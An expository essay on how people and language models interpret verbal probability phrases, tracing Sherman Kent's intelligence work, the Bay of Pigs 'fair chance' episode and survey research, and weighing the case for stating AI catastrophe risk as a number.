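# Misread probability words and the case for putting numbers on AI risk

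## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

A probability phrase, such as "likely", "fair chance" or "serious possibility", states how likely something is without giving a number. Officials, journalists and scientists rely on these phrases when they write about the future, and so do people who write about the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) leads to a catastrophe. But readers attach very different probabilities to the same phrase. Some forecasters conclude that people who warn of an AI catastrophe and people who dismiss the warning should both state, as a percentage, how likely they think a catastrophe is.

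That percentage would be a subjective probability, which is a measure from 0 to 100% of how strongly a person expects an event, whether or not there are frequencies to compute it from. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but nobody can count past AI catastrophes, so a figure of 10% for one is a judgment. The figure also needs a definition of "AI catastrophe". The term can mean any very large harm that AI causes, and people who estimate its probability have variously meant human extinction, loss of human control, or the death of a tenth of humanity.

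The argument for stating probabilities as numbers is much older than the worry about AI. Most of it comes from American intelligence work in the early Cold War, as do two relevant stories, one about Yugoslavia and one about Cuba.

### A "serious possibility" in 1951

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment for the most senior policymakers, on whether Yugoslavia would be invaded that year. Yugoslavia's communist government had broken with Moscow, and the Soviet satellite states were making military preparations. In the key sentence the agencies wrote that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". About twenty specialists had worked on the draft, and a committee under the Director of Central Intelligence had revised and approved the final text.

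Sherman Kent, a member of the board that presided over the drafting, described what happened next in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A few days after publication, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, whose members were probably the estimate's most important readers, informally asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent replied that his own figure was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, all of whom had agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. The lowest figure was about 20%, the highest was about 80%, and the others fell in between.

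The phrase had meant different things to the writers and their readers, and also to different writers. Kent and his colleague Max Foster, a lawyer, were more troubled by the confusion among the writers. This was the twenty-ninth estimate from their office, and Kent wondered whether the board had spent five months agreeing on wording without agreeing on what it meant. A reader who finds a phrase unclear can ask about it, as the chairman did, but board members who believe they agree have no reason to ask, so they can all sign the same estimate even if one expects peace and another expects war.

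The story is weak evidence. Kent told it about thirteen years later, and it concerns one phrase and a handful of colleagues. He collected their odds only after the text was out, when some of them may have been putting a number on it for the first time. The story gave him a good reason to measure how people read such phrases, but he tried to standardize the vocabulary instead.

### Kent's table, and his rule about "possible"

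Kent illustrated the problem with the example of a briefing officer describing an aerial photograph. The officer reports that the runway is 10,000 feet long, which is close to plain fact. He then says that this is "almost certainly" a military airfield. Somebody knows whether that is true, but the officer has only circumstantial evidence, which Kent thought took him about 90 percent of the way to certainty. Finally, he says that the country will "probably" lengthen the runway. Perhaps nobody knows whether it will, since its government may not have decided. Policymakers care most about judgments like the last two, because they concern the matters that rival states work hardest to hide. An analyst who makes such a judgment is quoting odds. He can state them in numbers, as actuaries and bookmakers do, or in rougher verbal equivalents. Kent concluded that the board had used no numbers in the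 Yugoslav estimate and had misused the verbal equivalents.

He and Foster first listed eleven phrases that seemed to express eleven grades of likelihood, and attached odds to each. They saw at once that this wouldn't work, because intelligence data were too inexact for such sharp distinctions, and even when an analyst could work out exact odds, no phrase would convey them exactly to the reader. On the second try they started from the numbers and kept five grades, with certainty and impossibility at the two ends.

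| Phrase | Kent's figure | Range this gives |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

The table's ranges leave gaps, so it has no phrase for a likelihood of 15% or of one in a thousand. But it would have exposed the disagreement over Yugoslavia before the estimate went out, because Kent, at 65%, would have had to argue for "probable", and the colleague at 20% for "probably not".

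Kent's table came with what he called his first cardinal rule, that writers must not modify the word "possible". In a race with ten horses, he observed, it is possible that any of them will win, including the one with three legs. The word covers everything between impossible and certain and doesn't indicate the odds. Kent wanted to reserve it for important events that the analyst can say only are neither certain nor ruled out. By writing "possible" without a modifier, the analyst could tell the policymaker to plan for such an event without claiming to know its odds. "Serious possibility" defeats this purpose, because "possible" often suggests rather low odds in ordinary speech, and "serious" raises them by an amount the reader has to guess.

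Some people at the agency did not want this ambiguity cleared up. Kent called them "poets", a label he admitted was mildly disapproving, and called his own side "mathematicians". The poets held that a writer on speculative matters can convey only a general sense, that rigid definitions give language a false precision, and that expressions like "may well" have a flavour worth keeping. Kent answered that this flavour comes from a suggestion of odds, and that a writer who uses "may well" hints at a likelihood he could not defend if he stated it. The poets replied that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that these readers will miss a careful writer's exact meaning however hard he works at it. Kent granted this and said that he deplored it.

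The mathematicians also disagreed among themselves. Photo-interpreters had drawn up their own strict definitions, in which "possible" meant roughly what Kent meant by "probable". The number of synonyms kept growing, and combining them could cause problems. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it likely" literally means about 56%, which no writer intends. Some colleagues pinned the table to their office walls, and others laughed at it. After Foster left, Kent gave up on getting an agreed vocabulary. Intelligence services have since adopted agreed scales, which are published tables that assign each permitted phrase a numerical range.

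People who want numbers for AI risk cite Kent as a forerunner, with some justification, but he did not ask for numbers in the text. He closed by urging analysts to isolate the judgment that matters, discuss it in terms of odds, and then assign it a word or phrase from the five categories. The percentages belonged in a key to the words. He gave two reasons for dropping the eleven-phrase list, and only one of them supports printing numbers. The first was that words cannot convey exact odds, which printing the figure would fix. The second was that the evidence does not support exact odds, a problem with the estimate itself that a printed figure would only make worse.

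Kent noted another difficulty in a footnote. A 30% chance of something grave is a highly significant finding, yet an analyst following the chart must call it "improbable" or "unlikely", which sounds far more dismissive than he means. Kent suggested using a few more words.

### A "fair chance" in 1961

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, a study of forecasting by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, begins with a misunderstanding from 1961. Early that year the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was training Cuban exiles to invade Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro, and the new president, John F. Kennedy, wanted the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to review the plan. The Chiefs agreed among themselves that it had about a 30% chance of success, but in writing they gave it "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean favourable odds, approved the invasion, and afterwards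 resented that his military advisers had not expressed their doubt more clearly. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, explained that he and his fellow officers had expected people to understand "a fair chance" as "not too good".

The official record complicates this story. In an evaluation dated 3 February 1961 and addressed to the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that "timely execution of this plan has a fair chance of ultimate success". The version that Friedman and colleagues quote lacks the word "ultimate", which matters because the Chiefs assessed initial and ultimate success separately. They gave a favourable assessment, with reservations, of the likelihood of *initial* military success. They wrote that ultimate success would depend on political factors, meaning a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. Without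 either, Castro's army could eventually overcome the beachhead.

The phrase appears again at the end of an annex, where it applies to only one part of the mission, holding a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and set off uprisings. A reader therefore had to work out what the Chiefs meant by both "success" and "fair", and a percentage would have helped only with "fair".

The evaluation as published contains no percentage. The 30% comes from Gray's own later account, which Friedman and colleagues take from Peter Wyden's 1979 history of the invasion. According to Wyden, Gray was still severely troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures. In the sixteen years since the invasion, it had become a famous defeat that people blamed partly on Gray's wording, so he had some reason to remember his private estimate as pessimistic. The figure may still be right, and *Kennedy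 and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998), a teaching case for Harvard's Kennedy School, gives some support for the pessimism. It reports that Gray's committee gave the Chiefs a somewhat pessimistic evaluation and that the Chiefs muted these doubts in their final text.

They attribute the muting mainly to the Chiefs' restraint, not to vocabulary. The Chiefs still saw themselves as briefing officers under the previous administration's rules and thought it impertinent to volunteer opinions on a CIA operation. Kennedy's people did not know this and took the lack of criticism for an endorsement. If that is right, some of the doubt was already lost before anyone chose the words "fair chance".

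The phrase also did not describe the operation that failed. The February plan was for a landing near the port of Trinidad, on Cuba's south coast. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, Kennedy discussed the evaluation with his advisers on 8 February, and on 11 March he declined to endorse a plan that involved the United States so openly. Four days later the CIA produced a new plan for a landing at the Bay of Pigs, about 100 miles to the west. The Chiefs judged it "feasible" but thought Trinidad had better prospects. Kennedy approved the revised plan at a meeting on 16 March. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* of a session of General Maxwell Taylor's official inquiry, a witness did not think anyone had presented the Chiefs' preference at that meeting. The change of site also removed the fallback that had made the scheme acceptable to Kennedy.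 A beaten force at Trinidad could have escaped into the mountains to fight as guerrillas, but the Bay of Pigs was surrounded by swamps and the mountains were eighty miles away.

The evidence is mixed on whether anyone misread "fair chance". McNamara, to whom the Chiefs had written, told the inquiry that they had considered the original plan marginal but still worth carrying out, according to a second State Department *Memorandum for the Record*. That is close to "not too good", although he too was speaking after the defeat. But the writer of a declassified account of the operation, now at the National Archives, summed up the same evaluation as "favorable", and Taylor's group concluded that the Chiefs had given the impression of approving the Bay of Pigs plan despite their reservations. The Chiefs' language seems to have allowed both readings. Even a written "30%" might not have stopped the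 invasion, because Kennedy had several other reasons to go ahead, including a very confident telegram from the exiles' chief military adviser four days before the landing.

Bates and Rosenbloom also report that three officers inspected the exiles' training camp in late February and put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15. The officers said the invasion would fail without surprise, so by their estimate it had at most a 15% chance of success. Yet the Chiefs' next report to the president was hedged and fairly optimistic. Supporters of numbers might find this awkward, because a number helps the decision-maker only if the people in between pass it on.

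### The argument in steps

With the history stripped out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. People read the same probability phrase in very different ways, and often do not notice.
2. They misread numbers less.
3. Forecasters can tell apart more grades of likelihood than a short list of phrases allows, so a phrase discards information that a number would have kept.
4. All of this holds for AI catastrophe as it does for wars and elections.
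5. Therefore people who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe should state it as a number.

Kent's experience supports the claim about phrases, but his table offers an alternative to using numbers. If loose wording is the only problem, defining the words might fix it without percentages. The case for numbers therefore has to show that they work better than a phrase whose meaning both sides have agreed on, not just better than the undefined "serious possibility" of 1951. Numbers keep readers from confusing 30% with 60%, but they can cause a different misreading, in which a reader mistakes a hunch for a measurement. The US National Intelligence Council gave this reason for avoiding figures in 2007, when it wrote that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend".

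The modern argument rejects Kent's view that eleven grades of probability were more than the evidence could support. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, shared Kent's doubts and asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance apart from greater conviction. Friedman and colleagues treat this as a question that data can answer. They took 888,328 forecasts about world politics from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, and replaced the numbers with coarser ones to match common verbal expressions. The coarser forecasts were consistently less accurate, even though experts tend to be overconfident and rounding might have helped by moderating their extreme judgments. So on questions of that kind, an analyst's sense of a difference between 60% and 70% does tend to reflect a real difference in likelihood. Friedman and colleagues' practical advice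 is milder than the conclusion in the list above, since they would keep the words and add numbers to them.

The extension to AI has the least support. The tournament asked questions whose answers would be known by a given date, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before then. A question about AI catastrophe may stay open for decades, and if the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. The extension also raises an old philosophical dispute. Friedman and colleagues cite John Stuart Mill's view that probability assessments have no real value unless they rest on large volumes of reliable data, and John Maynard Keynes's remark about such uncertain matters that "We simply do not know."

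Kent partly shared this view. He reserved an unqualified "possible" for important events to which nobody can attach odds, so a reader who puts AI catastrophe in that class could follow him exactly by writing "possible" and giving no number. Supporters of subjective probability deny that any events belong in that class. They argue that a government deciding how much to spend against a danger is already acting as if the danger had some rough likelihood, so it may as well write the figure down where others can dispute it.

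Kent's worry is easier to reconcile with the demand for a number if one separates likelihood from confidence, which is how good the basis for an estimate is. Friedman and colleagues use the example of a fair coin. Most people would give heads a 50% chance and hold that estimate with high confidence. Somebody could also give an invasion a 50% chance while knowing almost nothing about it, but should then add a sentence about the basis for the estimate. Friedman and colleagues find that foreign policy analysts often seem to confuse likelihood with confidence, using "high confidence" to mean "very likely".

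### The version written for AI risk

In 2024 a product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts from the public, set out the argument for AI. The manager was replying to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. The manager started by observing that everybody makes claims about the future, including people who dislike forecasts. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but it is too vague for anyone to check.

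Much of the argument relies on an invented example of two people who disagree about existential risk from AI, roughly the risk of human extinction or a disaster just as permanent. One puts the risk at one in a million, the other at 10%. They agree that they would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, but the first would move to one in a thousand and the second only to 10.2%. Their estimates would change so differently because the first had given such an attack a 1% chance and the second 80%. Putting numbers on their views therefore reveals an underlying disagreement about the next few years, which they can check against events.

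The first person's figures in the example are inconsistent. The author describes this person's move as tenfold, but it is a thousandfold. Anyone who gives the cyberattack a 1% chance, and gives catastrophe a one in a thousand chance if the attack comes, must put the overall risk of catastrophe at one in 100,000 at least, which is ten times the figure this person started with. A tenfold move, to one in 100,000, would have been consistent. The second person's numbers are consistent, and they imply that this person should drop to 9.2% if the attack never comes. The mistake somewhat supports the case for numbers, because no one could have caught it if the two people had said "very unlikely" and "a real concern".

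Kent's table would have hidden the difference between these two people's estimates. A 10% risk falls under "almost certainly not". One in a million is below that phrase's range, but no other phrase is closer, so they would use the same words even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100,000. The person at 10% may well regard the situation as an emergency, yet would be telling the public that a catastrophe almost certainly will not happen. This is a much more severe form of the problem in Kent's footnote. He built his table for questions like the one about Yugoslavia, where estimates ranged from 20% to 80%. Much of the disagreement about AI catastrophe is over low probabilities, for which his table has only one phrase.

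The same reply to Narayanan and Kapoor includes a real case, the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021 *Foreign Policy* ran a headline that Moscow "probably" would not invade. On 28 January 2022 President Biden spoke of a "distinct possibility", an expression Kent had tried to ban. On 9 February an Al Jazeera headline flatly denied that Russia would invade. These statements are hard to combine into a single estimate. The combined forecast on Metaculus was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion came on 24 February. One success, picked out afterwards by someone who works for the platform, is not much evidence that such forecasts are accurate, but it does show a use of numbers that Kent hardly touched on. A series of percentages lets a reader see that opinion is moving, and how fast, whereas "probably not" followed six weeks later by "distinct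 possibility" could be a large change or no change.

Numerical forecasts can also be scored. The Metaculus author argues that if someone's AI forecasts are repeatedly wrong on questions that resolve within a year or two, there is less reason to trust that person's view of the distant ones. This is the closest the argument comes to connecting the tournament questions to the question about catastrophe. It assumes that skill on near-term questions carries over to the distant one, which is plausible, but a person could be good at predicting next year's AI systems and have no special insight into whether they will lead to disaster.

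The author also concedes that, for policymakers, the exact spread of people's estimates matters less than the work that goes into them, which is identifying the events that would precede a catastrophe and deciding what level of risk would be unacceptable. This claim is more modest than the conclusion in the list, though an official who sets an unacceptable level will still need a numerical estimate of the risk to compare with it.

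## How differently do people read the same phrase?

Kent learned what odds a roomful of colleagues attached to a single phrase, "serious possibility". Some years later, a group of intelligence analysts at NATO who were worried about the same problem tested sixteen phrases on twenty-three officers who read intelligence, ranking from squadron leader to lieutenant general. The analysts wrote sentences that were identical except for the words of probability, such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia" and the same sentence with "almost certain" in place of "highly likely". The officers wrote down the percentage they would take from each sentence if they read it in an intelligence article.

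*Handbook for Decision Analysis* (Barclay, Brown and Kelly, 1977), a manual for American defence officials, described this survey twenty-two years before *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), the CIA-published book that people often credit for it. Barclay and colleagues plotted every answer as a dot and shaded in the ranges from Kent's table. The officers mostly agreed about "better than even", but in general Barclay and colleagues saw "tremendous variation". The officers knew Kent's scale but were plainly not using it.

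Because only the phrase changed between sentences, the officers' views about the Soviet Union cannot explain why one phrase got a higher probability than another. Those views might explain some of the differences between officers, since anyone who thought an invasion far-fetched could have given every sentence a lower probability. The sample was also narrow, with twenty-three officers reading about one invasion.

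The handbook also has a story much like Kent's, about an intelligence analyst who wrote that a cease-fire was holding but "could be broken within a week". When asked for a number, he said he had meant a 30% chance. A colleague who had helped him prepare the statement put it at 80%, though until then both had believed they agreed.

### Stable averages, scattered readers

Larger studies found more consistency, at least in the averages. In *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, Lichtenstein and Newman (1967) collected numerical readings of 41 phrases from 188 people and found them reasonably consistent. In 1990 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz pooled 20 studies covering 52 expressions. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports that Mosteller and Youtz found broad agreement between different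 populations on most of the expressions.

The exception was "possible", which some people put near zero and others near 50%, so few readers have its average in mind. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, reports that people use and understand "possible" for anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Kent wanted to keep the word free of any odds, and readers do not seem to have agreed on any.

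The averages also don't depend much on how a researcher asks the question. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, studied 18 phrases in three ways. They asked people for the single best number for a phrase, the range of numbers that would suit it, and the phrases that would suit a given number. The three methods gave highly consistent results that agreed with earlier work. Phrases built on "probable" meant the same as phrases built on "likely".

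*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) is the most recent pooling of studies. It combined 21 articles from 1967 to 2018 and kept the 35 phrases that at least four of them had examined. Most samples were small, with a median of 70 people, and about half consisted of students. The average readings rose in fairly even steps from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", which Vogel and colleagues describe as a consensus across studies.

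The studies agree on the order of the phrases and their rough position, but not on the exact numbers. Vogel and colleagues tested whether the studies' averages for each phrase differed by more than chance, and for 29 of the 35 phrases they clearly did. In a comparison they cite, British, Greek and Malaysian groups ranked 23 phrases in much the same order but attached considerably different numbers to them.

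In a larger and more recent study, *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked 809 members of the public about seven phrases that American intelligence agencies use. The participants came from a pool in which Australians were the largest group. They saw each phrase by itself and gave the lowest, best and highest probability it could mean. Their best estimates averaged 22% for "unlikely" and 75% for "likely". In an earlier study by David Budescu and others, which used sentences from climate reports, the averages were 44% and 54%. Readers in both studies put "likely" above "unlikely", but the gap was 53 points for the phrases alone and 10 points for the climate sentences.

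The table below gives averages for six phrases. It mixes three kinds of spread because the sources report different ones. For "possible", the spread is the range of probabilities that people use the word for. A standard deviation shows how much individual readers differ from one another. A margin of error shows only how precisely the researchers estimated the average, so it can be narrow even when readers disagree widely.

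| Phrase | Average | Spread | What the spread measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 7% | 0–14% | Margin of error on the average | Vogel and colleagues |
| Unlikely | 29% | 8–50% | One standard deviation between readers, either side | Wintle and colleagues |
| Possible | 42% | 17–89% | Range of probabilities people use it for | Ulmer and colleagues |
| Perhaps | 50% | 43–57% | Margin of error on the average | Vogel and colleagues |
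| Likely | 73% | 60–86% | One standard deviation between readers, either side | Wintle and colleagues |
| Definite | 95% | 90–99% | Margin of error on the average | Vogel and colleagues |

The figures for "likely" and "unlikely" come from the main part of the study by Wintle and colleagues, in which 924 people read the phrases in sentences from intelligence reports. These figures therefore differ slightly from the 75% and 22% above. About three-quarters of the readers had some access to the ranges the agencies intended, and the spread would probably have been wider without that help.

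The table suggests that two people could misunderstand each other even when the average reading is well known. If the answers followed a bell curve, two readers picked at random would differ by about 15 points on "likely" and about 23 points on "unlikely". These figures are rough because real answers are more lopsided than a bell curve. Some pairs will be much further apart, since individual readings of "likely" in the 1989 study ran from 50% to 95%. The average of 73% is useful for predicting the typical reaction of a large audience, but much less useful to an adviser briefing one minister, who may take "likely" to mean barely better than even.

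People tend to be consistent in how they use and interpret these phrases, so the scatter isn't carelessness. Dhami and Wallsten (2005), in *Interpersonal Comparison of Subjective Probabilities*, compared people's personal vocabularies and found them extremely varied. But when they ranked each person's phrases from weakest to strongest, phrases at the same rank meant similar things. One person's "fair chance" might mean the same as another's "quite possible". A reader who knew all of a writer's phrases could therefore translate them rather well, but most readers see only one sentence.

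Whether people know about these differences is the part of the argument with the thinnest evidence. Vogel and colleagues cite 1988 work by the Norwegian psychologists Wibecke Brun and Karl Halvor Teigen for the claim that most people are unaware of how ambiguous the phrases are and how much other people's readings vary. The data that Vogel and colleagues took from that work for their own averages came from only 16 psychology students. Brun and Teigen also observed that physicians preferred to give probabilities in words, while patients preferred to get them as numbers, as one would expect if speakers find their own phrases clear. Kent's board and the two cease-fire analysts fit the pattern too, but people retell such stories because the gap was surprising, and they rarely record the times when colleagues compare odds and find that they match.

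The case for numbers relies on people not noticing that they read the same phrase differently. The measurements leave little doubt that readings differ. It is plausible that people fail to notice, but the evidence for this is mostly anecdotes and a few small studies.

### How well each number fits a phrase

A survey that asks for one number per phrase doesn't show how vague the phrase is even to one person. Someone who writes 75% for "likely" would probably also accept 70% or 80%, and might accept 65% reluctantly. In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) set out to measure this vagueness with a curve called a membership function. It shows how well each probability from 0 to 100% fits the phrase, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

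*Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995) explains how researchers obtain such a curve. To avoid using numerals, they show a person two spinners, discs with a coloured sector whose size represents a probability. The person decides which spinner the phrase describes better, and by how much. After many pairs, the researchers can calculate a score for how well the phrase fits each probability. People gave much the same judgments when they repeated the task, and later work showed that asking them to rate each probability directly gives similar curves.

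An invented reader shows how the curve works. Suppose she would never use "likely" for anything below 55% or above 90%, and thinks 75% fits it best. Wintle and colleagues turned three answers of this kind into a curve by joining them with straight lines, which makes a triangle:

- At 55% and at 90% the fit is 0, and at 75% it is 1.
- At 65%, halfway up the left side, the fit is (65 − 55) / (75 − 55) = 0.5.
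- At 85%, on the way down, the fit is (90 − 85) / (90 − 75), or about 0.33.
- At 50% the fit is 0, so she would think a writer who called an even chance "likely" was misusing the word.

If she has to give a single number, she can average all the probabilities, weighting each by its fit. For a triangle, this is the mean of the three corners, (55 + 75 + 90) / 3, or about 73%. It is slightly below her best value of 75% because the left side of her triangle is longer. If she has to give a range, she can choose a minimum fit and include every probability that meets it. The probabilities that fit at least half as well as the best value lie between 65% and 82.5%.

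A fit of 0.5 at 65% means that 65% is a middling example of "likely", much as a stool is a middling example of a chair. It does not mean that there is a 50% chance the writer meant 65%. The curve is not a probability distribution, so the scores need not add up to any particular total.

Most of the curves researchers have measured have a single peak, often lopsided, and cover a wide range of probabilities. The few narrow curves are mostly for terms that name a specific value, such as "toss-up" or "even odds".

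So surveys that ask for a single number exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. A reader whose best value for "likely" is 65% and another whose best value is 75% may both accept 70%, and wouldn't feel that they had misunderstood each other. But the members of Kent's board at 20% and 80% would each have had to accept a very wide range of values to agree on a number.

Budescu and Wallsten also assume that people keep the whole range of probabilities in mind while they listen and narrow it, possibly to one value, when they have to act. If that is right, the misunderstanding may not arise until then. An official can read "likely" in January without committing to a number, then settle on one when a budget is due and the writer is not there to clarify.

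### What changes the reading

The same person may also read the same phrase differently in different sentences. Ulmer and colleagues summarise several experiments in which people took an expression to mean a higher probability when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. This is the effect of the base rate, or how often such events generally happen. If a forecaster calls rain in November "likely" and snow in May "likely", listeners will tend to think the rain is more probable. They seem to combine the forecaster's words with what they already believe about the weather.

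People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome is more severe, even if the base rate is the same. In a 2006 experiment by Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert, people interpreted "possible" as more likely when the condition was deafness than when it was insomnia, although the two were equally common. One explanation is that speakers tactfully hedge more when the consequences are serious, so a patient who hears that deafness is "possible" may suspect the doctor of softening the news and assume a higher probability.

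People's readings vary more when the wording is negative. In the study by Wintle and colleagues, the standard deviations were about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" but only 13 for "likely" and "very likely". People also don't read opposite phrases symmetrically. Lichtenstein and Newman found that "quite likely" averaged 79%, but "quite unlikely" averaged 11% instead of the symmetrical 21%.

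Wintle and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra scatter in how people read negative phrases. Positive phrases draw attention to reasons an event might happen, while negative phrases draw attention to the event not happening, without saying what would happen instead. People also more readily notice events that happen than events that don't, so they get less practice at judging what "unlikely" means.

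Besides leading readers to the wrong numbers, a probability phrase can affect their decisions through its positive or negative wording, even when the number stays the same. In an experiment that Wintle and colleagues cite, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when its effectiveness was "some possibility" as when it was "quite uncertain", even though a separate group had assigned the two phrases the same probability. The recommendations apparently differed because one phrase points towards success and the other towards failure.

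### Phrases about catastrophe

An AI catastrophe would be extremely severe, and nothing like it has happened before, so severity and base rate have opposite effects on how people read "a real possibility of catastrophe." A reader who thinks mainly about the lack of precedent should take the phrase to mean a low number. A reader who thinks mainly about extinction, and suspects the writer of softening the message, should take it to mean a higher one. The experiments show the direction of each effect but not its size for an outcome like this. Researchers can compare deafness with insomnia because both are ordinary conditions and their frequency can be held equal, but human extinction has no equally common counterpart.

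Still, the severity studies imply that writers on AI risk can't assume "possible" or "a small chance" will be read as it would be in a weather forecast. Two readers who disagree about how bad the outcome would be may also disagree about what odds the writer has stated, even if the writer had one figure in mind. This is a problem for "AI catastrophe", which has no fixed definition, and stating a number would not supply one. Budescu and Wallsten point out that a precise probability of a vague event, such as a 70% chance that the temperature at noon will be "warm", is meaningless.

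If the writer softened the message, an upward reading brings the reader closer to what the writer believes. It is a mistake if the writer meant "possible" literally or had already exaggerated for effect. The reader can't tell from the phrase alone which of these the writer did.

Many people who worry about an AI catastrophe think it improbable but far too probable to ignore, so they need phrases for probabilities of perhaps 1% or 5%. The obvious choices are negative phrases such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely", which readers interpret least consistently. On average, readers also place extreme phrases too close to the middle of the scale. Participants in the study by Wintle and colleagues, for example, gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than the range that American intelligence agencies intend.

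Of the 35 phrases that Vogel and colleagues pooled, "impossible" had the lowest average, at 7%. Averages this close to zero are a little misleading, because a few oddly high answers can pull them up and no answer can fall below zero to offset them. In Mosteller and Youtz's older figures, "impossible" is much nearer to zero. But a writer who thinks the risk is 1% and wants to convey that to the average reader would struggle to find a suitable phrase in either collection.

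Readers' existing opinions may matter more than either base rates or severity. Budescu and others found that people's readings of the phrases in climate reports correlated with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Wintle and colleagues looked for a link between political orientation and readings of sentences from intelligence reports, and did not detect one in people's best estimates. AI risk seems closer to climate change, because many readers already have a firm opinion about whether the danger is real. If so, a sceptic and a worried reader could each read the same hedged sentence and think the author more or less agrees with them.

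That is an inference, because none of these experiments was designed to test phrases about AI risk. Participants judged phrases on their own, or in sentences on subjects such as invasion, illness and climate. A direct test would be cheap. Researchers could repeat the NATO analysts' Czechoslovakia exercise with an AI disaster, varying the size of the disaster as well as the phrase. They could also ask each reader to guess other readers' answers, which would properly test the weakly supported claim that people don't notice how differently they read the same phrase.

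### Language models as readers

Language models now read and write hedged sentences too. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5, to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven probability expressions. They repeated each question ten times per model and compared the answers with the human averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled.

The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and their numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" were very close to the human ones. The largest gap was at "possible", which the models put near 51% on average and people near 37%. The models' numbers also varied most from model to model on this expression. For most of the other expressions, the models gave somewhat higher numbers than people did. The human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 85% and the models' to about 96%,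 so the two words are closer to exact opposites in the models' numbers than in people's. Petridis and colleagues suspected that the upward shift was greater for negative expressions, but the difference was only about two points and they do not regard it as established.

If a model uses words the way it reads them, this shift could mislead people. A patient whose chatbot calls side effects "unlikely" would infer a lower risk than the model had assigned. Petridis and colleagues tested part of this assumption by giving each model a number, asking for a matching phrase, and then asking separately what number the phrase meant. On average, GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original, and Claude Opus 4.5's was within 6.6. Four smaller models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than they would have done by answering 50 every time. So the larger models use probability words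 consistently, though not quite as people do.

These phrases were presented in isolation, but the statement a phrase accompanies can also change how it is read. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Catarina Belem and others, who found that models assign a higher probability to the same phrase when they treat the statement as true than when they treat it as false. People do this too, but the effect was much larger in the models. If a user asks a chatbot what an expert meant by "a serious possibility" of AI catastrophe, the answer might therefore partly reflect the model's own estimate of the risk.

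In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report far bigger differences between models and people. They collected human readings of 115 phrases and compared some of these with values for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. People put "very likely" at about 85%, but the value for GPT-4o was about 36%. The figures were 92% and 68% for "almost certain", and 66% and zero for "likely".

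Duan and colleagues produced these values by having GPT-4o answer science questions and attach phrases to its answers, then fitting a value to each phrase according to how often the answers were right. A low value for "very likely" therefore means that GPT-4o tended to be wrong when it used the phrase, which is a fault in its judgment of its own answers. It may still understand the phrase perfectly well, so nobody should use these figures to guess how a model would interpret "very likely" in someone else's sentence. Some of the values also look unstable. Three phrases share exactly the same value of 0.355, and the value for "likely" implies that the answer is certain to be wrong, which is hard to believe. The fit may rest on very few examples of some phrases.

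## Can an agreed scale of words prevent misreading?

Readers interpret probability phrases differently, so an obvious remedy is for writers to publish the meanings they intend. Kent's table of five phrases was an early attempt. American and British intelligence analysts now use agreed scales, as do the scientists who write the main international reports on climate change. The case for printing numbers is much weaker if readers understand the phrases as these scales define them.

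### Three official scales

The American scale comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive better known as ICD 203. Analysts at the US intelligence agencies, which the Office (ODNI) oversees, must take their expressions of likelihood from this scale. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, which appears in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Under the UK Government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, they should explain any other probability wording they use.

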